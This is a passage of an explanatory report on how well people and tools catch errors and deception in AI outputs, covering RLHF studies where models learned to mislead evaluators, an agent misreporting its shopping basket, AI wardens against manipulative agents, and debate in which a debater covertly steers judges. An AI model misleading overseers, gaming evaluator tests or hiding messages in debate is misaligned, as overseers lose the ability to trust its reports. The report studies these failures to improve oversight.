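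Time was a clearer sign of success, with participants spending an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Repairing a defect also takes time, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have prevented the misses. The successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which fits with stopping to read and think. Measuring oversight by counting clicks and messages could easily make the less careful reviewer look like the better one.

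### After a visible failure

Seeing a failure might make people more careful with what comes next. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment recalled that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, which tested how long such an effect lasts, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

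The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it remained so after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But the 11 cases came from only six people. Participants who met the silent defect before any visible failure in that round fixed about 39%, compared with 50% after a recent failure, so most of the contrast comes from the very low score of those six people. Nothing about a correct task explains why they did so much worse than people who had seen no failure at all. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds, an occasional visible mistake by an AI system won't keep its reviewers alert for long.

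The experiment was easier than real work in some ways and harder in others. The programs were short, and the agent's first attempt was wrong in two thirds of the tasks, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. Reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. But some participants said they made less effort because nothing was at stake, and most were not advanced programmers.

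### A better display of an agent's steps

Agents that browse the web produce a long record of what they did, and a person checking the result has to search it for mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked for a better way to present this record. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI.

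In the first study, participants used the agent's normal display. In one task, they asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. In another task, the agent recorded that it had put three items in a shopping basket. The participant read this and believed it, but the basket held only two.

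The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised the fewest wrong answers (39%) with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most (65%) with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The size of this gap is unreliable because the tasks differed between the summaries. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows mostly the agent's plan, and a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly.

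For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display, with links to the relevant parts of the record. Each participant judged four answers with the usual display and four with the new one. The answers, half of which were wrong, came from real runs of the agent with OpenAI's GPT-5. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

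| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the new display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. The averages they report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose slightly only because false alarms fell from two to none. With the usual display, d′ was about 1.5 and c about 0.6, so participants were moderately good at telling right answers from wrong ones and somewhat reluctant to call an answer wrong.

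The rise in confidence is worrying because people who are surer of a wrong answer have less reason to ask someone else to check it. One possible cause is the green tick that the display put beside each requirement the agent recorded as met, even when the agent was wrong. With only 11 misses under each display, the true rise could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. The gain in speed is also uncertain, since its confidence interval includes zero.

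Participants often checked the parts that were easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The programmers who reran a supplied example did much the same. One participant said they could confirm particular facts but could not tell whether the agent's search was complete.

### How training on approval selects the errors people miss

In these experiments, either researchers planted the errors or an agent made them while working. Training can also affect which errors an AI system makes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model learns to avoid errors that raters catch, because those get low scores, but an error they overlook scores as well as a correct answer. The errors that remain after training are therefore mostly ones that raters overlook.

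Training a model on raters' judgments can lower the share of its errors that they catch. Suppose that half of a model's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and that raters catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Out of 100 errors, they catch 55. Now suppose that training reduces each kind of error by the percentage that raters catch, so obvious errors fall by 90% and subtle ones by 20%. That leaves 5 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, of which raters will catch only 28%. This happens even though the raters are no worse at spotting either kind of error and the model hasn't had to learn a new way to mislead them. In signal detection terms, the curve for false outputs has moved closer to the curve for sound ones, which lowers d′.

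A lower hit rate does not always mean more harm. If correct answers replace the errors that training removed, 45 errors remain and raters miss about 33 of them, fewer than the 45 they missed before. But if the model can't find the correct answers and instead makes more of the kinds of errors that survived training, there are still 100 errors, and raters miss 72. The danger is greatest on tasks where a convincing answer is easier for a model to produce than a correct one.

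Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. The researchers then trained both with rewards meant to imitate human approval.

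For the questions, the researchers used two versions of the reward, one based on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they first watched how people check code. People usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the answers to questions, and 10 students experienced in Python evaluated the programs. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong output that an evaluator accepts, which is a miss in the signal detection terms used here.

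| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Misses, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed. In one case, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

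The evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and more reluctant to object. Assuming that half of the answers were correct, the rates for the model trained on general preferences imply that d′ fell from about 0.5 to 0.1 and c rose from about 0.15 to 0.6. This estimate is rough because Wen and colleagues calculated misses only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

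Evaluators spent at least as long checking outputs after training as before, so less effort doesn't explain the decline. They used the full three minutes for questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training its inventions were more convincing and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all of them. One passed four of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on the kind of tests the model had learned to pass.

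As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models by rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. The share of correct outputs rose, and the miss rate increased much less than under approval training. On the questions, the reward didn't depend on how persuasive the arguments were. The arguments stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. So training by reward doesn't make errors much harder to catch if the reward depends on correctness.

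### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard procedure with no special encouragement to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward model, the program that imitated human approval, was given none of the passage. The model being trained could seldom find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so the model being trained could raise its reward only by sounding more persuasive.

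Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on the questions with the reward for general preferences. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, asked it to reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy remained close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original result seems to depend partly on the older model or on other details of the training.

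This is the closest thing to a replication on a newer model, but Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human evaluators. A model that is right 72% of the time might still make errors that are harder to catch than before, and nobody seems to have published a test of that. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment, in which the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. In the LessWrong version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

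In a reply included in the same post, Wen and colleagues say that many companies cut long texts during training because they lack the computing power to do otherwise. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to represent a rater who has no time to check an answer against a long article.

Chandna and colleagues make the stronger case that the training wasn't standard, since a developer who noticed that most questions had become unanswerable would fix the problem. But their result and Wen's control both suggest that models learn to give more true answers when the reward can distinguish true answers from false ones, and may learn to persuade when it can't. As AI systems take on work that raters can't verify in the time they have, more training will use rewards that can't make this distinction, even if the software has no mistakes. Chandna and colleagues accept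 the general risk, and say that training on users' feedback has already led systems in use to mislead people.

### Short time limits and non-specialists

Another objection is that Wen and colleagues made the evaluators' task unreasonably hard. The evaluators had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,800 words, which take around a quarter of an hour to read. With enough time, they could have searched the passage for an invented quotation and found that it wasn't there. People without a time limit had supplied the correct answers to these questions. The evaluators were also not specialists, although the researchers had dropped applicants who did badly in a trial round. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they varied neither the time limit nor the evaluators' ability.

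The objection is a strong reason not to use the evaluators' miss rates as an estimate for experts, but a weaker reason to doubt the change that training produced, because the evaluators worked under the same limits before and after. More time would probably shrink that change for invented quotations, which are easy to look up. It might shrink it less for a program that passes every test the reviewer thinks of, since the reviewer would have to think of a different kind of test.

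People still missed many errors in studies with more generous conditions. Peer reviewers with specialist knowledge and nearly two hours per manuscript found about a third of the planted errors. The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment could work until they were satisfied, and even the advanced ones left 43% of the silent defects unfixed. No training process had selected these errors for being easy to overlook. A test of whether approval training makes errors harder to catch would need to give specialists a current model's mistakes from before and after such training, with enough time to check both.

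## Whether second readers, AI assistants and proof of origin make up for weak inspection

An organisation whose reviewers miss many errors can have a second person check each output. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the two people tend to miss the same errors.

### What pooling several readers can add

When several equally good readers rate how suspicious an output seems, averaging their ratings cancels part of the random variation but leaves the typical gap between the ratings of false and sound outputs unchanged. Averaging can't cancel variation that the readers share. If an invented reference looks convincing to all of them, the average rating will be as wrong as each individual one.

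The correlation ρ measures how much of the variation the readers share, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. For n readers, the average rating has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single reader. Dividing the gap by the new standard deviation gives

pooled d′ = d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

As n grows, the pooled value approaches d′/√ρ. The table starts from the reviewer used in earlier examples, who has a d′ of 1.35.

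| Readers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 1.74 | 1.56 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 2.34 | 1.98 | 1.65 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 3.02 | 2.25 | 1.74 | 1.47 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.02 | 1.91 | 1.51 |

If readers' errors correlate at 0.5 and false alarms are held at 5%, a second reader raises the hit rate from 38% to 47%, and adding more readers cannot raise it above 60%. Two readers whose errors are unrelated do as well as an unlimited number whose errors correlate at 0.5. Adding one reviewer who works differently, for example by looking up every citation, is therefore better than adding several more who read the text in the same way.

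Different readers' mistakes are probably highly correlated when outputs are falsified. A forger who discards failed attempts keeps the ones that would fool most people, and training a model on human approval, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, can similarly leave errors that most people would miss.

The formula also assumes that readers share how suspicious they are. If each reader only answers yes or no, and the organisation investigates whenever either says yes, the team loses information. Two readers with unrelated errors, each with a hit rate of 38% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, would catch 62% of fakes and flag about 10% of sound outputs. This gives a d′ of 1.60, compared with 1.91 for averaged ratings.

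### Double reading in breast screening

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured the gain from a second reader in 99,013 screening examinations from 2013 to 2015. The first readers recalled 2,928 women for further tests, and 616 of them had cancer. The second readers, who didn't know the first readers' verdicts, recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, an increase of 13%. The second reading produced about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first reading.

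Recalling a woman when either reader is suspicious lowers the threshold, so some of the extra cancers would have turned up if the first readers had recalled more women. Separating this effect from better discrimination, which d′ measures, requires the total number of cancers, including those both readers missed. If 800 to 1,000 of the women had cancer, d′ was about 6% to 11% higher with two readers than with one. Averaging the ratings of two readers with unrelated errors would raise it by 41%. This recall rule explains part of the shortfall, but the two readers also seem to have missed many of the same cancers.

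*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* found a similar benefit in a smaller comparison of 28,636 women. Double reading detected 148 cancers, compared with 137 for single reading, which raised the hit rate from 87.8% to 94.8%. The recall rate rose only from 4.6% to 4.8%.

A second reviewer could help more with written reports, because a single reviewer finds fewer of the errors. Two peer reviewers who each notice 30% of the errors in a manuscript would together notice 51% if they missed errors independently. In practice they would notice fewer, since some planted errors in the BMJ trials were much easier to spot than others.

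### Computer prompts and what they leave unmarked

Hospitals were trying to replace the second reader with software long before the current generation of AI. The older systems, called computer-aided detection (CAD), marked suspicious areas on a mammogram. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* found only one study of adequate quality, which covered 28,204 women in the UK. One reader using CAD detected 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers detected 7.06, but the reader using CAD recalled more women (3.9% against 3.4%). American hospitals adopted CAD widely, but Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit.

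One reason may be that people stop looking where the software has not marked anything. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, trained 24 people without medical expertise to find one particular cancer, which appeared in 2% of the images. Red boxes correctly marked 60% of the cancers. For another 20%, the box was in the wrong place, and for the remaining 20% there was no box. The participants knew that the boxes could be wrong.

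| Prompt | Cancers missed |
|---|---|
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% |
| No box on this image | 25.8% |
| No prompts in use (separate experiment) | 10.2% |

When the prompts failed to mark a cancer, people missed it two and a half times as often as a separate group who worked without prompts. The prompted group's overall miss rate, weighted by how often each kind of prompt appeared, was 11.5%, so the prompts did not reduce missed cancers overall. The prompted group also had to look at five times as many images in the rare-cancer condition, which could have made them less careful.

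When people had to look for several kinds of mass, the prompts did reduce the share of rare cancers missed, from 20% to about 10%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 13% to about 36%. The d′ calculated from these averages was about 2.0 without prompts and 1.6 with them, so participants found more cancers because they had become much more willing to report one.

Radiologists are also susceptible. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

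| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch's ideas for reducing the bias include showing users how probable each suggestion is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions.

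In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they judged the same cases with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median hit rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that they also made slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases when using the AI.

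Some of this drop may have come from readers using a stricter threshold for raising an alarm. On 14 mammograms without cancer that the AI had wrongly marked, their false-alarm rate also fell, from 79% to 61%. The AI's failure to mark some cancers should have led readers to raise fewer alarms, and its wrong marks on healthy tissue should have led them to raise more, yet they raised fewer on both kinds of case. The researchers had deliberately chosen cases the AI got wrong for 28 of the 60 in the test. Readers also took longer on cases with many prompts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives median reading times of 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

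### Why screening trials still show gains

AI that misleads radiologists when it is wrong can still improve detection overall if it is right often enough. Suppose readers find 71% of cancers unaided but, with AI, find 95% of those it marks and 39% of those it misses. The AI then improves detection if it marks more than 57% of all cancers. A checker with the same blind spots as the system it checks might mark a far smaller share of falsified outputs, and inspectors who are reassured by it could then miss more of them than they would unaided.

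Current screening systems appear to be well above the break-even point. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial whose final results appear in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

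AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. Both groups had a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, so the improvement did not come from recalling more women without cancer. These rates give a d′ of about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and required 44% less reading by radiologists.

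The trial also counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, many of which screening has missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI did not make these cancers much more common. A larger trial should give a more precise answer. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the NHS has begun recruiting for it. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

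Smaller experiments suggest how AI produces both the gains and the extra misses. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read mammograms with and without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. RSNA (2025) reports that AI made them more accurate and led them to give more of their attention to suspicious areas. This helps when the AI marks the right areas, but it leaves less attention for the rest of the image.

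Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's. This should make them less likely to make the same errors as the AI, and that independence makes a second opinion valuable.

Without further evidence, reviewers of AI-written work can't expect an AI assistant to help them as much as it helps in mammogram screening. Developers of screening software can train it on many mammograms with confirmed diagnoses, and tumours don't change to avoid detection. No comparable collection of confirmed falsifications by AI systems exists, and the system that checks an output may have learned from the same data as the system that falsified it.

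### Software that looks for fakes and wrong answers

A detector can also work alone and choose which outputs a person should examine. Like people, detectors have trouble with unfamiliar fakes. In Tordjman's X-ray test, GPT-4o was less accurate on fakes it had not generated. Assuming it had no bias toward answering "real" or "fake", its d′ fell from about 2.1 to 1.4, roughly the radiologists' level.

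Software's flags are also unreliable when fakes are rare. If one output in 1,000 is fake and a detector catches 99% of fakes but also flags 1% of sound outputs, only 9% of its flags will be correct. That may be good enough for choosing what to check thoroughly, but not for rejecting work automatically.

Detecting a wrong answer requires a different signal from detecting a synthetic image. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose one that needs no answer key. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and the researchers calculate how improbable each part of the answer is under the second model. In their example, the first model confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and the second model assigns that year a low probability.

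On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this measure had an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. In the equal-width model, these correspond to d′ values of about 0.9 and 0.3. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the measure would catch about 22% of wrong answers. It did worse on arithmetic problems, and on some factual questions the first model's own uncertainty worked better.

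On the exam questions, the method worked even when the second model was not much more capable than the first. Gorbett and Jana suggest that differences between the models matter more. This fits the pooling formula, because different models are less likely to share errors. They tested only small open models, with at most eight billion parameters. The method also can't reveal a mistake that both models have learned, because the second model will assign it a high probability too.

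### Critiques and private warnings

A second AI can describe suspected faults instead of giving a score. In the simplest form of *critique*, one AI system produces an answer and another, or a fresh copy of the same one, is instructed to find faults in it. The inspector reads the answer and the critique, and checks each alleged fault against the source, the data or the code.

A critique changes the inspector's task from searching for an unknown error to checking a particular claim. This could help with the silent defects that programmers missed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where most of the failures came before anyone had run a test that would reveal the defect. A programmer who would not have thought to test a refund can easily do so once a critique mentions it. But a critic can report faults that don't exist, which takes up the inspector's time. If it finds nothing, the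 inspector may become less careful, like the people who missed cancers in mammograms that had no red box.

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a related kind of help during conversations. Each of the 120 participants had four conversations with an AI agent and made a decision after each one: whom to hire, which files to open to a coding agent, which business strategy to present and where to invest. In two of the four conversations, the agent had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. Half of the experimental conditions also included a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send the participant private warnings but could not block the agent's messages.

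Participants made the choice the malicious agent steered them toward 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden ran on an older and less capable model than the agent, so an overseer's assistant may not need to be as capable as the system it monitors.

Some participants would presumably have made the agent's preferred choice anyway, so 65.4% overstates how often it manipulated them. The warnings also made people less willing to follow good advice, lowering honest agents' success by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, for example, the warden often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. Malicious agents' success fell much more, by 35 points, so the warnings did more than make people suspicious of everything. But the malicious agent was an ordinary model following a prompt, and an agent trained against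 the warden might learn to persuade people without triggering a warning.

### How debate is supposed to work

In a basic version of debate, researchers take a question with two possible answers and assign each answer to one copy of an AI system. The copies take turns arguing for their own answer and attacking the other's. The inspector, who couldn't have answered the question unaided, acts as judge, reading the exchange and choosing a winner. If developers use debate for training, they reward the winner.

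The method depends on true answers being easier to defend than false ones. The honest debater only has to find a false step in the opponent's argument that the judge can check, and doesn't have to teach the judge the whole subject. If a skilled liar can make every step look sound, or make the honest debater's true objections seem petty, the honest debater loses this advantage.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe encouraging early results. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that people judged more accurately after debates than after "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with more capable consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

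In these comparisons, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. A real system usually gives its best answer, and that answer is usually right. Users know this, so they have good reason to trust the system and may trust it too much. Recchia and colleagues therefore tested people who knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

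### When the AI is usually right

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Every question had two possible answers, and the AI's initial answer was right for three of the four. Participants answered each question, talked to the AI for as long as they wanted and then answered again. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

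Participants' accuracy rose to 71% after they talked to the AI, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all of its initial answers. Those who had read both sides scored 73% and the others 69%, and the preplanned analysis found no significant overall benefit from reading both sides. Reading both sides did make people more accurate when the AI's initial answer was wrong, which is when oversight matters most. That finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

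Some of the successful corrections were easier than catching a deceptive system would be. In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the AI's first answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the AI simply gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what they learned by questioning it, or both. A system that told a consistent false story would give a questioner fewer contradictions to find.

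The second study gave people better conditions. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They first saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and the answer was right for three quarters of the questions. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

The extra guidance did not improve average accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts later judged that only about 40% of the AI's suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. The AI was from 2023, and a current one might suggest better questions.

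Doing research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. This happened even in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. One question in the study asked for the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both translations began with the same words for "At the funeral, I", so confirming those words would not help a reader choose between them, but it could still make the AI seem knowledgeable.

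Ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answer. The group was small and two of its members did very badly, but the results suggest that seeing the AI's answer made reviewers more alike. If so, their errors would be more correlated, and adding more reviewers would help less.

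Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to an AI model did better than either people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly. One explanation is that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. They could then do better than either people or the model alone without catching any false answers by questioning the model. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that talking longer did harm. But accepting the model's answer only when they don't know their own will stop working for overseers as models become able to answer nearly every question they can.

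This is consistent with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues cite. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination usually beat both when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI when the AI was better.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than people who had only read a leading model's own answer. Their studies used two simple methods and non-specialists, so they are not evidence that debate fails. They show that researchers need to report accuracy separately for cases where the AI is wrong, because someone who accepts everything in these studies would score 75% while catching none of the AI's errors.

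### Steering a judge without lying

Even if debate leads judges to the right verdict, the debaters may influence them in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that debaters can choose which true claims to present, in what order and with what emphasis. A debater could win honestly on the question asked and still leave the judge with an impression that serves another purpose. For example, an AI could correctly argue that a piece of code is safe to run while choosing examples that make a competing system look unreliable.

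Holland and colleagues study this in a mathematical version of debate in which one debater, A, claims that a long computation ends in "yes". The computation can include steps that depend on human judgement. At each step:

1. A states how probable it is that the next result is "yes".
2. The opponent, B, either lets this pass or objects.
3. If B lets it pass, the debaters pick the next result at random, using A's stated probability.
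4. If B objects, the debate stops and the judge estimates the probability for that one step. B wins if A's figure was wrong by more than a set tolerance, and otherwise A wins.

If B never objects, the last result determines the verdict. The judge examines at most one step, however long the computation is, so debate could in principle extend oversight to work that people can't check in full.

The tolerance lets A shift each probability slightly without losing, and A can choose the direction of the shifts to convey something unrelated to the question. Each shift conveys very little, but Holland and colleagues prove that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose that the opponent also look for small shifts that persist over several rounds. This limits the shifts A can make but gives the judge more work.

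The proof concerns how much information the debate transmits, not whether a human judge would notice that information or change their mind because of it. The result may plausibly extend to manipulation by framing, but this work did not test that. The protocol is also far from practical. With the proof's constants and a moderately sensitive computation, settling one objection would take at least about 20 million samples of human judgement. Real debates would rely on a few fallible judgements, which would give debaters more room to influence the outcome.

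### Signed files and records of origin

The methods described so far end with a person deciding whether something seems right, but some other checks give the same result however convincing the output looks.

A *digital signature* can show that a file has not changed since a particular device or organisation signed it. A CT scanner would calculate a short code from the contents of each scan file and sign the code with a secret key. A hospital could check the signature with a matching public key. Changing even one pixel would produce a different code, and the check would fail. This would expose the attack by Mirsky and colleagues, whether it added or removed a tumour.

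A signature proves where a file came from but doesn't prove that its content is true. A scanner will sign a scan filed under the wrong patient's name, and an intruder who controls the scanner can alter the image before it is signed. If an AI company signed every answer its chatbot gave, the false answers would have valid signatures too. Checking signatures is close to perfect at detecting tampering after signing, but no better than guessing at detecting falsehoods already in the file.

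A missing signature is evidence of forgery only if genuine files normally have one. If half of a hospital's scanners don't sign their images, a forger can claim that an unsigned fake came from an older machine. Ordinary processing also breaks signatures, so hospital software that sharpens every scan would have to sign its own output and identify the original.

A *provenance record* extends this into a history of the file, listing who or what created it and each later change. The equivalent for an AI agent is a log of the pages it opened, the commands it ran and the results it received. This log can show that the agent never opened a paper it cites, or that an experiment in its report never took place.

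The log is trustworthy only if the agent can't write or edit it. For example, a log from the shop's own server would have shown that the web-browsing agent's record of its shopping basket was false. Even with a complete and accurate log, the inspector still has to decide whether the agent correctly interpreted what it found.

### Rerunning the work and checking proofs

When an AI system reports the results of a calculation, someone else can rerun its code on the original data to check whether the reported numbers came from that code and data. This would catch an invented table, which a reader could not detect by looking at it. Rerunning is less conclusive when the calculation involves random choices, because genuine results may differ slightly between runs.

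Rerunning code repeats any mistakes in it. The billing program that ignored refunds would produce the same wrong balances every time. A second program written independently from the same instructions would be a better check, though two AI systems might misread the instructions in the same way. Rerunning an analysis also can't show that the data are genuine. To check whether a western blot was forged, a laboratory might have to repeat the experiment, which could take months.

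For mathematics and some software, a *machine-checked proof* gives the strongest guarantee. The AI system writes its argument in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The argument's persuasiveness doesn't affect the result. A person can know that a proof of thousands of lines is valid without understanding it, provided that the checker is sound and the proof adds no assumptions of its own.

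People still have to read the statement that the proof establishes, because a valid proof may concern a different question if the statement defines a term in an unusual way. Similarly, trying to prove that the billing program meets its specification would expose the missing refunds if the specification said that refunds reduce what a member owes. If the specification mentioned only charges and cancellations, the faulty program could pass.

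| Check | What it establishes | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The file is unchanged since the key's holder signed it | Whether the content was true when signed |
| Provenance record | Which sources, tools and changes led to the output | Whether the record is complete and the conclusions follow |
| Rerun | The code and data produce the reported result | Whether the code is right and the data are genuine |
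| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement means what the reader needs |

Most AI-written reports mix claims that these checks can settle with claims they can't. A program can confirm that a cited paper exists and that a total is correct, but not that the paper supports the argument or that the report has left nothing important out. An organisation can require AI systems to supply the code, data and sources behind each claim, so that reviewers spend less time on what a machine can check. Reviewers would still need to be good at judging the rest, and they may be less inclined to doubt it after seeing many claims pass the automated checks.

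## A worked estimate of what a review team would catch

Suppose a review team receives 10,000 AI outputs a week, of which 10 are falsified. Its members look briefly at every output, flag the most suspicious, and have time to investigate about 100 of those thoroughly. If a brief look takes 36 seconds and an investigation takes 30 minutes, the work takes 150 hours a week, or about four full-time jobs.

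The investigation budget determines how many false alarms the team can afford. At most 10 of the 100 flags can be correct, so at least 90 of them fall on sound outputs. There are 9,990 sound outputs, which caps the false-alarm rate at about 1%. In the equal-width model, 1% of sound outputs arouse suspicion more than 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so the threshold has to be there. The curve for falsified outputs lies d′ further to the right, and the share of it above the threshold is

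hit rate = Φ(d′ − 2.33)

For a d′ of 1.35, this is Φ(−0.98), or 16%.

| Whose d′ | d′ | Hit rate | Fakes caught per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who guesses | 0 | 1% | 0.1 |
| People in a typical deepfake study | 0.28 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Warned radiologists, synthetic X-rays | 1.35 | 16% | 1.6 |
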